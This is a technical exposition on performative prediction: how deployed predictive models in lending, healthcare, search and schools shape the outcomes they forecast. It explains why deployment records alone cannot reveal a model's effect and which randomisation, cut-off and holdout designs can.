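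The most direct remedy is to keep a random holdout group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score, and to fit the next version to them alone. Patients who had a score but no treatment aren't a substitute, because they may have gone untreated due to a low score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women in the holdout group would get the usual care without a score, so those who need aspirin would be less likely to get it, and more women in the group would develop the condition.

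They argue that the holdout is still justified in many settings because it confines the cost of inaccurate prediction to a limited group, while the alternatives spread it over everybody. Under their assumptions, which include steady drift in the true risk, the total cost grows no faster than N^(2/3) for a population of size N, so a population a thousand times larger would bear at most about a hundred times the cost.

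### Why a before-and-after comparison isn't enough

A lender with no holdout group can archive its old records, even if it trains only on recent data, and compare the default rate before the launch with the rate now. In the running example, this gives the correct effect of five points (75% minus 70%) because nothing changes except the model.

Lee and Zrnic (2026) observe in *Partially Performative Prediction* that a model usually shifts some of the data while other changes happen independently of it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) illustrates this with hospital readmissions. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever the hospital does, while a readmission model changes their outcomes by triggering preventive care. Both appear in the records as a change in how many patients return.

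Changes that a model didn't cause can greatly increase its error. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and tested on data from 2018 to 2023. Its average daily error in forecasting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 in the training data to 7.42, with most of the deterioration between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic. This was a simulation, so the model can't have altered anyone's care. If the hospital had been using the model, a before-and-after comparison would have attributed the pandemic's effects to it.

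In the lending example, outside conditions act through μ, the difference the record makes by itself. A risky record matters less in a strong economy and more in a recession. In the table, μ was 0.2 before the launch and has since moved to one of three values, and the lender has retrained until its model is stable.

| μ now | Default before launch | Default now without the model | Default now with the model | Before-and-after estimate | True effect |
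|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (stronger economy) | 70% | 66% | 70% | 0 points | 4 points |
| 0.20 (no change) | 70% | 70% | 75% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 0.24 (recession) | 70% | 74% | 80% | 10 points | 6 points |

The comparison misses all of the harm in the first case and overstates it by four points in the last. The true effect also varies, because a group that looks riskier gets higher forecasts and therefore higher interest rates. Subtracting a separate estimate of the outside trend would correct the error, but the lender would have to know how the default rate would have changed without the model, which is the missing baseline.

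Data collected before deployment may also reflect treatment given to prevent the outcome. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that some women in the data behind the original pre-eclampsia score may already have taken aspirin because their doctors were worried about them. The researchers assume that the effect was small.

The first row of the table can arise easily. The lender launches with θ = 0.2 and forecasts that 70% of the risky group will default. The economy then improves, so μ falls to 0.16, and 70% of the group default. The forecast is right, the default rate is the same as before the launch, and a refit returns θ = 0.2. If the economy had stayed the same, the lender could have worked out the strength of the feedback from its first two refits by dividing the second change in the model by the first, as Hardt shows. Here the first change is 0.2 and the second is zero, so the calculation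 gives a feedback strength of zero, even though the model is causing four extra defaults for every hundred risky applicants.

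## Testing whether a model moves outcomes at all

The missing baseline matters only if the model has a sizeable effect on outcomes. If a lender's forecasts barely change who defaults, the records it collects today show what would happen without the model almost as well as pre-deployment records would. Forecast errors then still measure how accurate the forecasts are, and any large rise in defaults must come mostly from something else. An evaluator should therefore find out how much the model can change outcomes before trying to rebuild the baseline.

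Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for this. They were thinking of digital platforms and competition law, but the definition applies to any firm that uses an algorithm on people. Performative power is the largest average change that the firm could cause by changing its algorithm:

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here U is a set of people and F is the set of actions open to the firm. The data point z(u) describes person u under current conditions, and z_f(u) describes the same person if the firm took action f. The function dist measures the distance between the two descriptions, E is the average over chance, and sup is the largest value over all the actions in F.

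The evaluator has to choose the people, the actions and the distance, and the result depends on each choice. On a video platform, U could be the viewers, with z(u) the time each spends on a certain kind of content. U could also be the creators, with z(u) describing what each produces. A ranking change might alter one group's behaviour a great deal and the other's hardly at all.

For the lender at its stable point, let z(u) be an applicant's probability of default and let the distance be the absolute difference between two probabilities. The table shows how the result varies with the other two choices.

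| People | Actions open to the lender | Performative power |
|---|---|---|
| Its own applicants | θ from 0.2 to 0.3 | 1 point |
| Its own applicants | θ from 0 to 0.5 | 5 points |
| Its own applicants | Any forecast for any applicant | 15 points |
| All borrowers in a town where it makes a tenth of the loans | θ from 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 points |

The 15 points come from forecasting 0% for the risky group, which lowers its default rate from 75% to 60%, and 100% for the safe group, which raises its rate from 25% to 40%. The fall and the rise cancel in the overall default rate but not in the distance, because the distance is an absolute difference.

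### What low power guarantees

If withdrawing the model is one of the actions in F, withdrawal would change outcomes by at most P on average. A low P therefore limits how far the model can be keeping people from where withdrawal would put them, on average and in either direction. For the lender, the limit is five points, which is also the true effect. But the definition compares actions at a fixed point in time, so it misses lasting damage that withdrawal wouldn't repair.

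Hardt and colleagues also prove that power limits the gain from steering. Suppose a firm fits a model θ_SL to the data that some earlier model φ produced, as in ordinary retraining. Let L be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance between data points. Then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_O) + 4LP.

The proof uses the fact that every available model would produce data within P of the present data, so the data from any two models are within 2P of each other. The loss of θ_SL can therefore be at most 2LP higher on the data it produces than on φ's data. On φ's data, θ_SL does at least as well as the performative optimum θ_O, whose loss there is at most 2LP higher than on the data θ_O produces. After deployment, the loss of θ_SL is therefore at most 4LP above that of θ_O. A firm with no performative power can do no better by steering the data than by fitting the data it has.

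The bound is much less informative when power is moderate. In the lending example with θ from 0 to 0.5, L is 1 and P is 0.05, so the bound allows a gain of up to 0.2. The lender actually gains about 0.004 by moving from the stable point to the optimum. The bound also applies to the firm's loss, and a small gain for the lender can come with a much larger effect on borrowers.

Firms that each have little power can also have a large effect together. Hardt and colleagues consider many firms that share the same loss, with each person choosing one of them at random. If 20 such lenders use the stable model, each one acting alone can shift default rates across the market by only a quarter of a point on average, but together they can shift those rates by five points. An evaluator who tested the lenders separately could conclude that none of them has much effect. When lenders buy their scores from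 the same vendor, it makes more sense to treat a change in the vendor's model as a single action.

### Why one measured effect is a lower bound

P is the largest effect among all the actions, so the effect of any one action can't exceed it. Suppose the lender tries θ = 0.3 on a random sample of applicants and finds that default probabilities move by one point. Then P is at least one point, subject to sampling error, but a different action might have a larger effect. An experiment that compares only overall default rates can miss even this effect, because the two groups' changes may cancel. Finding no effect is therefore only weak evidence that the lender lacks power.

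An experiment on the social network X shows that testing the wrong action can miss a model's effect. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023, either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one of posts from accounts they followed. Among users who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among users who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one changed each figure by a point or less, and neither change was statistically significant.

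This is partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. An evaluator who tested only turning the algorithm off would have found almost no influence. An earlier study replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones during the 2020 US election and found almost no influence. Some of the asymmetry on X could also reflect differences between the users, who had settled on their original feeds before the experiment. Neither switch had a significant effect on party identification, so the findings also depended on which outcome was measured.

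### Using the order of results

Ranking changes on content platforms are convenient to study. A platform's scores vary continuously but its display slots are discrete, so a slight change in scores can move an item from the second slot to the first and sharply increase the attention it gets. Hardt and colleagues use this jump in their "discrete display design" to find a lower bound on performative power, which is easier than estimating the effect of each prediction on its outcome.

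The quantity to measure is the effect of position, β, which is the average change in the chance that a viewer picks the top item when the platform swaps the top two. Hardt and colleagues connect β to power, P, by letting F contain every change in scores up to the largest gap between any viewer's top two items. One of these changes swaps the top two items for everybody at once. Its effect on what people choose is at least its effect on whether they choose the top item, so P ≥ β.

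The last step assumes that each viewer's choice depends only on what the platform shows that viewer. Otherwise, swapping items for one person at a time might have a different effect from swapping them for everyone. The assumption is reasonable for clicks on search results over a short period, since searchers rarely see one another's clicks. It would be harder to defend for videos that spread because friends share them.

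Existing studies of position can therefore be used to measure performative power. Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam estimated the effect of position in search advertising by comparing ads near the score cut-off between the first and second slots. Ads just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in clicks there comes from the slot. The top slot brought an extra 0.0048 clicks per display, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of 0.0233. By the argument above, the search engine's performative power over what people click is at least 0.0048.

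### An experiment on online search

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect with a randomised experiment that needed no cooperation from the search engines. The background was a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for demoting rival price-comparison services in its search results while displaying its own in prominent boxes.

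The researchers wrote a browser extension that rearranged results on Google and Bing before the page appeared. For each query, it randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, hide the advertisements and shopping boxes, or do both. This delayed the page by about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks during their everyday searches, and the researchers kept 45,625 of those clicks. Almost 99% of the clicks they kept were on Google.

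Moving Google's top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points, or more than half. On the 3.2% of occasions when Google displayed a shopping box, the researchers estimated that demoting the top result by one place and putting ads and boxes on the page together cut its clicks by 66%, compared with a page that had neither change.

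In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. A search engine that checked its ranking against clicks would therefore find support for any of these orders, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them as close to performatively stable. Google's usual top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did there, so Google's own order reflected relevance to some extent.

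The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for all users. The Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom, which suggests the result isn't specific to this group. The Bing estimates come from only about 600 queries.

To see what such an effect means for a business, the evaluator has to multiply it by the share of people it reaches. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a hypothetical price-comparison site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks in the top two results. They assume a 66% loss of clicks from first place and a loss one fifth smaller from second, and use the smaller figure, about 53%, for both. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that this number is high only if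 a firm has both a strong effect on its own users and a large share of the relevant traffic.

### Detecting drift that the model causes

These methods compare outcomes under different actions. An organisation can also monitor incoming data for signs that the model is changing them. Many already run drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when new data differ from old, but ordinary detectors can't identify the cause. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that even the alarm may mislead, because it indicates only an apparent change between the particular stretches of data the detector compared.

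In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) try to isolate a model's effect on outcomes by varying the predictions. Their method, CheckerBoard, divides the range of one feature into blocks and gives every case in a block the same prediction, whatever the model would have predicted. After a fixed number of cases, it reverses the predictions and starts a new trial. If predictions are self-fulfilling, cases that match the current prediction should become more common in each block during the trial, and the pattern should reverse when the predictions do. Changes with outside causes should not follow this schedule. A statistical test then compares changes where predictions were right with changes where they were wrong.

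In simulated streams of 100,000 cases, the method usually detected strong feedback but usually missed weak feedback. In one set of tests with self-negating predictions, it detected the weakest feedback in 4% of runs, feedback ten times stronger in half of them, and feedback a hundred times stronger in all of them. Sudden outside changes caused little trouble unless they came more often than the reversals. Across all the experiments, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%. The upper end is far above the 1% implied by the significance threshold, though Gower-Winter and colleagues call the false alarm rate low.

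They also added artificial feedback to three real datasets, because they found none with known performative drift. CheckerBoard was nearly perfect on the water quality and loan approval data, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed on the credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent.

The standard detector ADWIN, used to monitor the features, did better than CheckerBoard when the deployed model caused the drift, though it can't distinguish that drift from any other kind. DDM, a standard detector that monitors the model's error rate, missed the feedback in every scenario. It detects rising errors, and self-fulfilling predictions can make errors fall.

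CheckerBoard has to run before the model reaches a stable point. Its detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when a fixed decision rule handled a quarter of the cases alongside it, and to 4% when the rule handled half. The rule had already pushed the data to a steady state, as at the lender's stable point, so no drift was left to detect. CheckerBoard also detects only changes that build up within a trial. Borrowers in the running example respond at once, so it would miss the effect even if the lender used it from the first day. Comparing default rates directly between high and low forecasts would work better.

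Both tests require some deliberately wrong predictions. That may be acceptable for video recommendations, but a lender would have to overcharge some good borrowers, and a hospital would have to give some patients misleading risk scores. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that evaluators will need another method where this is unethical or impractical.

### Power is not the same as harm

Performative power measures how far a model moves people, regardless of direction. Compared with no model, forecasting 100% for everybody would raise default rates as much as forecasting 0% would lower them, so both forecasts would move people equally far. A hospital warning system has high power if it prevents many deaths. Hardt and colleagues treat power as a sign of "potential for harm" that justifies a closer look, and say a finding of harm needs further argument.

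They also give an example in which power does translate into losses. A firm approves everyone whose score is above a bar. Applicants can pay to raise their scores, which doesn't make them better risks, and each will spend up to what approval is worth to them beyond their best alternative. If the firm anticipates this, it raises the bar by exactly the increase in score that this spending would buy. Then the only people who reach the new bar are those who would have cleared the original one without paying, so the firm's decisions are as accurate as possible. But applicants who only just qualify have spent everything that approval was worth to them. If they had an equally good alternative, they would pay nothing and the firm would have no power over them.

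A low average can also hide severe effects on a few people. Suppose a new lending rule affects only 40 of 10,000 applicants and raises each one's chance of default from 20% to 95%. The average change across all applicants is 0.3 percentage points, the same as if everyone's risk had moved by that amount. Rules with a cut-off tend to concentrate effects because moving the cut-off mainly affects people near it. An evaluator can calculate power separately for those people. For the 40 applicants in this example, it is 75 points.

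## Why one model's records cannot reveal its own effect

Experiments on feeds and search results change what people see, but most organisations that deploy a model have run no such experiment. They have a record of each person's features, the model's prediction and the outcome, often for millions of people. If all the records come from one model that always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, then without further assumptions, no analysis of them can separate what the model caused from what would have happened anyway.

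### The quantity to estimate

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, define the target as an expected outcome under an intervention:

M(x, p) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = p)].

Here Ŷ is the model's prediction, and do(Ŷ = p) means setting it to p, whatever the model would have predicted. M(x, p) is the average outcome for people with features x if they all received the prediction p.

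The causal graph has three arrows. Features affect the prediction (X → Ŷ) because the model computes the prediction from them. Features also affect the outcome directly (X → Y), since some borrowers would struggle to repay at any interest rate. The prediction affects the outcome too (Ŷ → Y), here by setting the interest rate. Chance accounts for the rest of the variation in Y.

In the lending example, M(x, p) = 1/2 + μx + ε(p − 1/2). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, this is 0.6 + 0.2p for the risky group. The default rate is 75% at the stable model's forecast of 75% and 70% at the no-model forecast of 50%, and the difference is the five points of harm. A lender that knew M could also calculate default rates under any new model before deploying it, by putting the new forecasts into the formula.

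Many causal studies fail because of a hidden common cause. A drug can look dangerous if doctors gave it to the sickest patients and nobody recorded how sick they were. The lender doesn't have this problem, because its forecast depends only on features it has on file. Wherever its records include people with features x and forecast p, their average outcome is M(x, p), but the records include only one p for each x.

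### The impossibility proof

An effect is identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. To prove that M is not identifiable, we need a second function that agrees with M on every record the model could produce but differs from it elsewhere. Let f be the deployed model, and suppose it is deterministic, meaning the same features always get the same prediction.

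1. Everyone with features x receives the prediction f(x), so the records contain no one with features x and any other prediction.
2. Define h(x, p) = M(x, f(x)). This function ignores p. It returns the true average outcome under the prediction that f would have made.
3. On every record p equals f(x), so h(x, p) = M(x, p). The two functions fit the records equally well, and more records of the same kind can't separate them.
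4. If predictions affect outcomes, there are some features x and some other prediction p′ for which M(x, p′) differs from M(x, f(x)). A new model that predicted p′ for those people would produce outcomes that h gets wrong.

For the lender at its stable point, h gives the risky group a default rate of 75% whatever the forecast. The true function, 0.6 + 0.2p, also gives 75% at p = 0.75, which is the only forecast that risky applicants receive. An analyst who chose h would conclude that the forecasts have no effect on defaults and that withdrawing the model would change nothing.

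Adding any multiple of p − f(x) to M produces another function that fits the records perfectly, because p − f(x) is zero on every record. So the effect of the forecast could be large or small, and in either direction, as long as the resulting probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

The records lack overlap, the condition that similar people received different predictions, which epidemiologists call positivity. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes a stochastic form from a deterministic one. Stochastic positivity fails when some combination of features and treatment happens not to appear in a sample, and a larger sample may fix that. Deterministic positivity fails when the combination can't occur at all. For example, the stable model can't give a risky applicant a forecast of 50%.

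The same obstacle arises in genetics. Researchers who link genetic variants to a trait have to adjust for ancestry, which they often estimate from the same variants, so a given set of variants always has the same ancestry estimate. *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2020) describes a regression of this kind in which any two coefficients that add up to 2 fit the data equally well, so the data determine the sum of the two effects but not each effect separately.

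An analyst might still try to account for the deployed model's influence by fitting a second model that takes the recorded prediction as an input. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on census data, with simulated outcomes that depended on people's features and, with strength α, on a prediction. The deployed model was a deterministic linear function of the features. Given 200,000 records, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, or to the features if the prediction was left out. Both versions fitted the records, but both were wrong once the deployed model changed. The version without the prediction was off by α times the gap between the old and new predictions, while the version with it was off by the entire gap, even when the true effect was zero. Including the prediction therefore gives larger errors than leaving it out when α is below 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner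 call identification "an important obstacle in practice" when analysts learn from observational data.

### Forecasting outcomes under a different model

Suppose the lender ignores its influence and uses its current records to forecast defaults under a replacement model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the error in this forecast when the effect of the prediction Ŷ is linear, so that the average outcome is g(x) + αŶ. Here g(x) is the features' direct contribution, and α corresponds to ε in the lending example.

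The best fit to data from the old model f is g(x) + αf(x). After the lender deploys a new model f′, the average outcome becomes g(x) + αf′(x). For a person with features x, the forecast is therefore off by α(f(x) − f′(x)). Squaring this and averaging over everyone gives

α² · E[(f(X) − f′(X))²].

In the theorem's noise-free setting, the extra loss under squared error equals this quantity. For other loss functions, the extra loss lies between m/2 and γ/2 times this quantity, where m and γ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. Because of the lower limit, even the best possible fit to the old data has extra loss if predictions affect outcomes and the two models predict differently.

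At the stable point, a lender considering a move from θ = 0.25 to θ = 0.3 would misjudge each group's default rate by 0.2 × 0.05, or one percentage point. For a move to θ = 0, the error would be 0.2 × 0.25, or five percentage points. The second move changes the forecasts five times as much, so its squared error is 25 times as large. Doubling ε to 0.4 would double the errors and quadruple the squared errors.

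The lender expects 75% of the risky group to default without the model, but the true figure is 70%. That five-point error equals the harm, which is the increase in defaults the model causes. Records from one model are therefore a reasonable guide to small updates, whose forecasts are close to the old ones, but a poor guide to the no-model baseline, whose forecasts may be far from them. The lender can't use the formula to correct the error because it doesn't know α.

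The error also disappears when the new model makes the same predictions as the old one, however strong the effect is. Near the stable point, each refit is almost the same as the last, so it will accurately forecast the next round's outcomes. This accuracy is not evidence that α is small.

### Different worlds with the same records

At the stable point the lender observes that 75% of the risky group and 25% of the safe group default. Both facts give the same equation, μ + 0.25ε = 0.25, which is the stable-point formula μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25 rearranged. One equation can't determine the two unknowns, μ and ε, and every world in the table satisfies this one.

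| μ | ε | Risky group's default rate at θ = 0.25 | Risky group's default rate with no model | Model's effect on risky group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 75% | 70% | 5 points higher |
| 0.25 | 0 | 75% | 75% | none |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 75% | 60% | 15 points higher |
| 0.30 | −0.2 | 75% | 80% | 5 points lower |

The running example is the world with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. In the world with μ = 0.25 and ε = 0, the forecasts have no influence and the lender has measured a real difference between the groups. Where ε is negative, a high forecast helps people repay, perhaps because the lender responds with advice or a longer repayment period. In every row, the forecasts are correct and a refit returns θ = 0.25. Even an analyst who knew the exact form of the relationship and lacked only the values of μ and ε could not use ten million records to work out which row was the true one.

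With the missing baseline, we could determine both μ and ε. If the no-model default rate is 70%, then μ and ε must both be 0.2. Conversely, a reliable estimate of ε would give the baseline.

Any single deterministic model leaves this gap, whether or not it is stable. When the lender deploys its first model, θ = 0.2, it sees a default rate of 74% and can infer only that μ + 0.2ε = 0.24. The next refit, θ = 0.24, gives a second equation, μ + 0.24ε = 0.248, so early refits can reveal ε if outside conditions stay the same. At the stable point, retraining returns the same model and hence the same equation. Perdomo and colleagues count the fact that a stable model needs no further retraining as an advantage, but it also means that routine updates stop giving an evaluator new evidence.

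The effect of a new model becomes hard to detect well before then. The first deployment raises the risky group's default rate by four points. With about 1,000 risky applicants under each policy, that difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A later refit from θ = 0.248 to θ = 0.2496 raises the rate by only 0.032 points, and detecting that would take about 15 million risky applicants under each model.

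The lender also loses a warning sign at the stable point. When it forecast 70% and saw 74%, it at least had a mismatch to explain. Without a mismatch, the simplest explanation of the records is that the model has no influence. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner put it, the data at a stable point "do not refute the optimality of the model". Perdomo shows that a forecaster can even actively shape outcomes while making forecasts that a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish from the real outcomes.

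In the lending example, the stable model depends on ε, so someone who knew μ could work backwards from 0.25 to ε. But Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the stable point is the same for every value of ε, and they call it "oblivious to the performative effects". In that case, even someone who knew everything else about the problem could not work out the strength of the effect from the stable model's parameters.

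### Outcomes with the system switched off

The proof so far concerns the effect of one prediction compared with another. Boeken and colleagues prove a similar result for the effect of using the system at all. Their causal model includes a switch for whether the system is in use, and separate functions determine outcomes when the switch is on and off.

Two worlds can be identical while the system is on but differ when it is off. Without the system, everyone's outcome might exceed what their features alone would produce by one unit in the first world and two units in the second. Records from the period of use are the same in both worlds, so they can't determine the deployment effect. Similarly, records from before a launch can't determine what will happen after it. Boeken and colleagues show that estimating the deployment effect, estimating the retraining effect and recovering the risk people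 would face without the system are mathematically the same problem.

This result implies that varying a model's predictions may not be enough to reveal its effect. Suppose a hospital randomised its risk scores. It would learn how patients fare with a high score compared with a low one, but not how they would fare if staff saw no score. To infer that, the hospital would have to argue that a particular score has the same effect as no score.

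### What the proofs assume

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that a model's effect on outcomes cannot be identified from its records when its predictions are deterministic and the analyst assumes little about how outcomes arise. They also show that some randomness in the predictions, or certain assumptions about how features and predictions combine, can make the effect identifiable.

Their graph leaves out any effect of the model on people's features. If applicants close credit cards because they know the lender counts them, a new model changes X as well as Y. The records might then contain nobody with the features applicants would have had without the model.

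The graph also assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. Suppose that a forecast changes a borrower's own chance of default with strength 0.2, as before, and that the average forecast among her neighbours changes it with strength 0.1, because high interest payments reduce local spending. If neighbours get the same forecast because their records are similar, changing one applicant's forecast has an effect of strength 0.2, but changing the model for everyone has an effect of strength 0.3. At θ = 0.25, the model would add 7.5 percentage points to the risky group's default rate, but an experiment that changed forecasts for isolated applicants would find an increase of only 5.

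Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that a model fitted to records of a full deployment captures the combined effect in this situation, but only if the neighbours' predictions match and one of the conditions for identification holds. Without such a condition, spillovers and changing features add more unknowns, while everyone with the same features still receives the same forecast.

### Changing people and learning about them

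A deployed model's influence also reduces what its owner can learn from new data in general. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that its developers refit to a sample of n people, at most m of whom change in any round in response to its predictions. The paper proves an upper limit on how much worse the refitted model could be than the best available model on the original population.

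Part of the limit comes from ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Another part grows with m/n, the share of people who react. If that share stays fixed, the limit never falls to zero, however large the sample. When the data respond strongly enough to the model, this second part grows exponentially with the number of retraining rounds.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with German employment records. They took 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and supposed that a job centre had used a fitted risk model to assign some of them to training. Fourteen days later, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 of the 60,147 people (3%). This guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the refitted model's average loss on the wider population exceeds its loss on the sample by no more than 0.30. Forecasting 50% for everybody would give a loss of 0.69 on the same scale.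 Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of the 0.30, and the 3% whose features changed account for the other 0.29.

A simulation with a second group varied the share of job seekers sent to training from 1% to 50% and assumed that the training always worked. The more people the programme helped, the weaker the guarantee became. The trade-off therefore applies to beneficial models as much as to harmful ones.

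These limits describe the worst case under general assumptions, so a looser limit doesn't prove that the actual error is larger. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' result on replacement models is firmer here because it includes a lower limit that rises with the square of the effect.

Rodemann and colleagues recommend that developers keep using the model fitted before anyone reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee, and use the later rounds to estimate how many people react. That estimate requires data on the sample from before and after each deployment. The changes shrink with each refit, so a lender that had kept only its two most recent rounds could easily conclude that almost nobody reacts to its forecasts.

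## Finding usable variation in deployment data

The proof that an evaluator can't learn a model's effect from its records alone assumes that people with the same features always get the same prediction. Many deployed systems break this assumption. Some organisations add noise to their scores, some act only when a score crosses a threshold, and most replace their models from time to time. An evaluator can then compare outcomes for similar people who got different predictions. How far to trust the comparison depends on why the predictions differed. Random differences are the most trustworthy because they are unrelated to the people concerned. The sources of variation below start with randomisation and move towards ones that need stronger assumptions.

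### Randomised predictions

Suppose the lender, at its stable point, tosses a coin for each risky applicant and changes the 75% forecast to either 70% or 80%. Under the true relationship, 0.6 + 0.2p, the two groups default at rates of 74% and 76%. The forecasts differ by ten points and the outcomes by two, so the estimate of ε is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, which is correct. A recession that raised defaults in both groups would cancel out, and so would applicant characteristics the lender had not recorded.

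Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call the condition behind this estimate output overlap. A new model has output overlap with the deployed one if, for people with any given features, the deployed model has some chance of making any prediction the new one would make. When this holds, the average outcome M(x, p) is the recorded average among people with features x and prediction p, and the evaluator needs no assumption about the shape of the effect. Some organisations add Laplace noise to their outputs to protect privacy. This noise can take any value, so it gives output overlap with every model. The lender's coin toss gives output overlap only for forecasts of 70% and 80%.

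The no-model forecast of 50% lies outside that range, so to estimate the baseline, the lender has to assume that the straight line between 70% and 80% continues down to 50%. If its interest rates drop sharply for forecasts below 60%, the estimate won't account for the drop.

Any amount of noise is enough in principle, but less noise requires more records. With a shift of five points either way, the gap in default rates is twice its standard error when about 3,750 risky applicants have received each forecast. With a shift of one point, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points and the required number rises to about 94,000. Even the larger shift gives a rough estimate. With 3,750 applicants per forecast, the standard error of ε is 0.1, so the lender would estimate the harm as five points with a standard error of 2.5.

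In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) tested for feedback by comparing the outcomes of groups given different predictions. The test detected feedback in many settings, but they also found "regions of indistinguishability", where the evaluator can't make enough interventions to detect it. If interventions are scarce, expensive or ethically doubtful, a trial that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one.

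An organisation that fully randomises its decisions can train a single predictor that serves many loss functions. Kim and Perdomo train theirs on records of people's features, a decision assigned uniformly at random, and the outcome. They prove that ordinary supervised learning is enough, even though each decision rule would produce different outcomes once in use. The number of records needed grows only polynomially with the required precision and the number of possible decisions. They make no assumption about how decisions affect outcomes, and a version of the result still holds if the mix of people later changes for outside reasons. The result doesn't cover applicants who change their features to get a better score.

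A lender could hardly collect data by setting interest rates at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently rules this out. A milder form of randomisation is to withhold the model from a randomly chosen group, which shows the no-model outcome directly, without extrapolation.

Randomisation fails when staff notice an odd score and correct it. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the interest rate each applicant was charged to the rate implied by their noisy forecast. Applicants whose forecasts were raised should also have the same features as those whose forecasts were lowered, apart from chance differences.

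### Cut-offs

Many organisations use a cutoff to turn a score into a label, then act on the label. People who score just above the cutoff and people who score just below it are nearly alike, but staff treat them differently. If outcomes jump at the cutoff, the size of the jump is an estimate of the effect of crossing it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

The method assumes that outcomes would change smoothly with the score if the label had no effect. This fails if applicants or staff can move a score across the line, which usually shows up as a cluster of scores on the favourable side. It also fails if another programme uses the same line, and the lender's records may not show this. Where the assumption holds, the estimate applies to people near the line. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that it extends to everyone if the features vary continuously and the effects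 of features and prediction add up. If the effects don't add up, the estimate is a poor guide to people far from the line.

#### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used cut-offs to evaluate a system that the state had relied on for years. Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system gave each student in grades 5 to 8 a score, the estimated probability of graduating from high school on time, and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Its models used more than 40 features, including attendance, test scores and family income. The department retrained them every year on the five most recent cohorts with known graduation results. It recommended that schools attend to high-risk students first, so a warning that worked would be self-negating.

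The researchers had scores and graduation results for about 215,000 students in four cohorts of eighth graders. They first examined discrimination, which is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The scores had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk.

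The scores were poorly calibrated, meaning that predicted probabilities did not match observed frequencies. They were consistently too low, and more so for White students. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students scored around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that worked through its list from the lowest score up would therefore have reached White students before equally at-risk students of other races.

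To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers used the way the department assigned labels. It put a margin of error around each score, about 0.03 either way for nearly everyone, and compared the resulting range with a threshold of 0.785. Students whose whole range fell below the threshold got a high-risk label, and those whose whole range lay above it got a low-risk label. The rest got a moderate-risk label. In practice the labels changed at scores of about 0.755 and 0.815. The effect of a high-risk label at the lower of these scores is

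τ = E[Y(high) − Y(moderate) | u(x) = 0.785],

where u(x) is the top of the student's range and Y(high) and Y(moderate) are 1 if the student would graduate on time with that label and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted a straight line to graduation results on each side of the cut-off and measured the gap between the lines where they met it. They used only students within 0.01 of the cut-off, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year.

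| Change of label | Students used | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | 2.2 points higher | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | 4.8 points higher | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high, students within 0.005 | 952 | 5.7 points higher | −4.0 to 15.5 |
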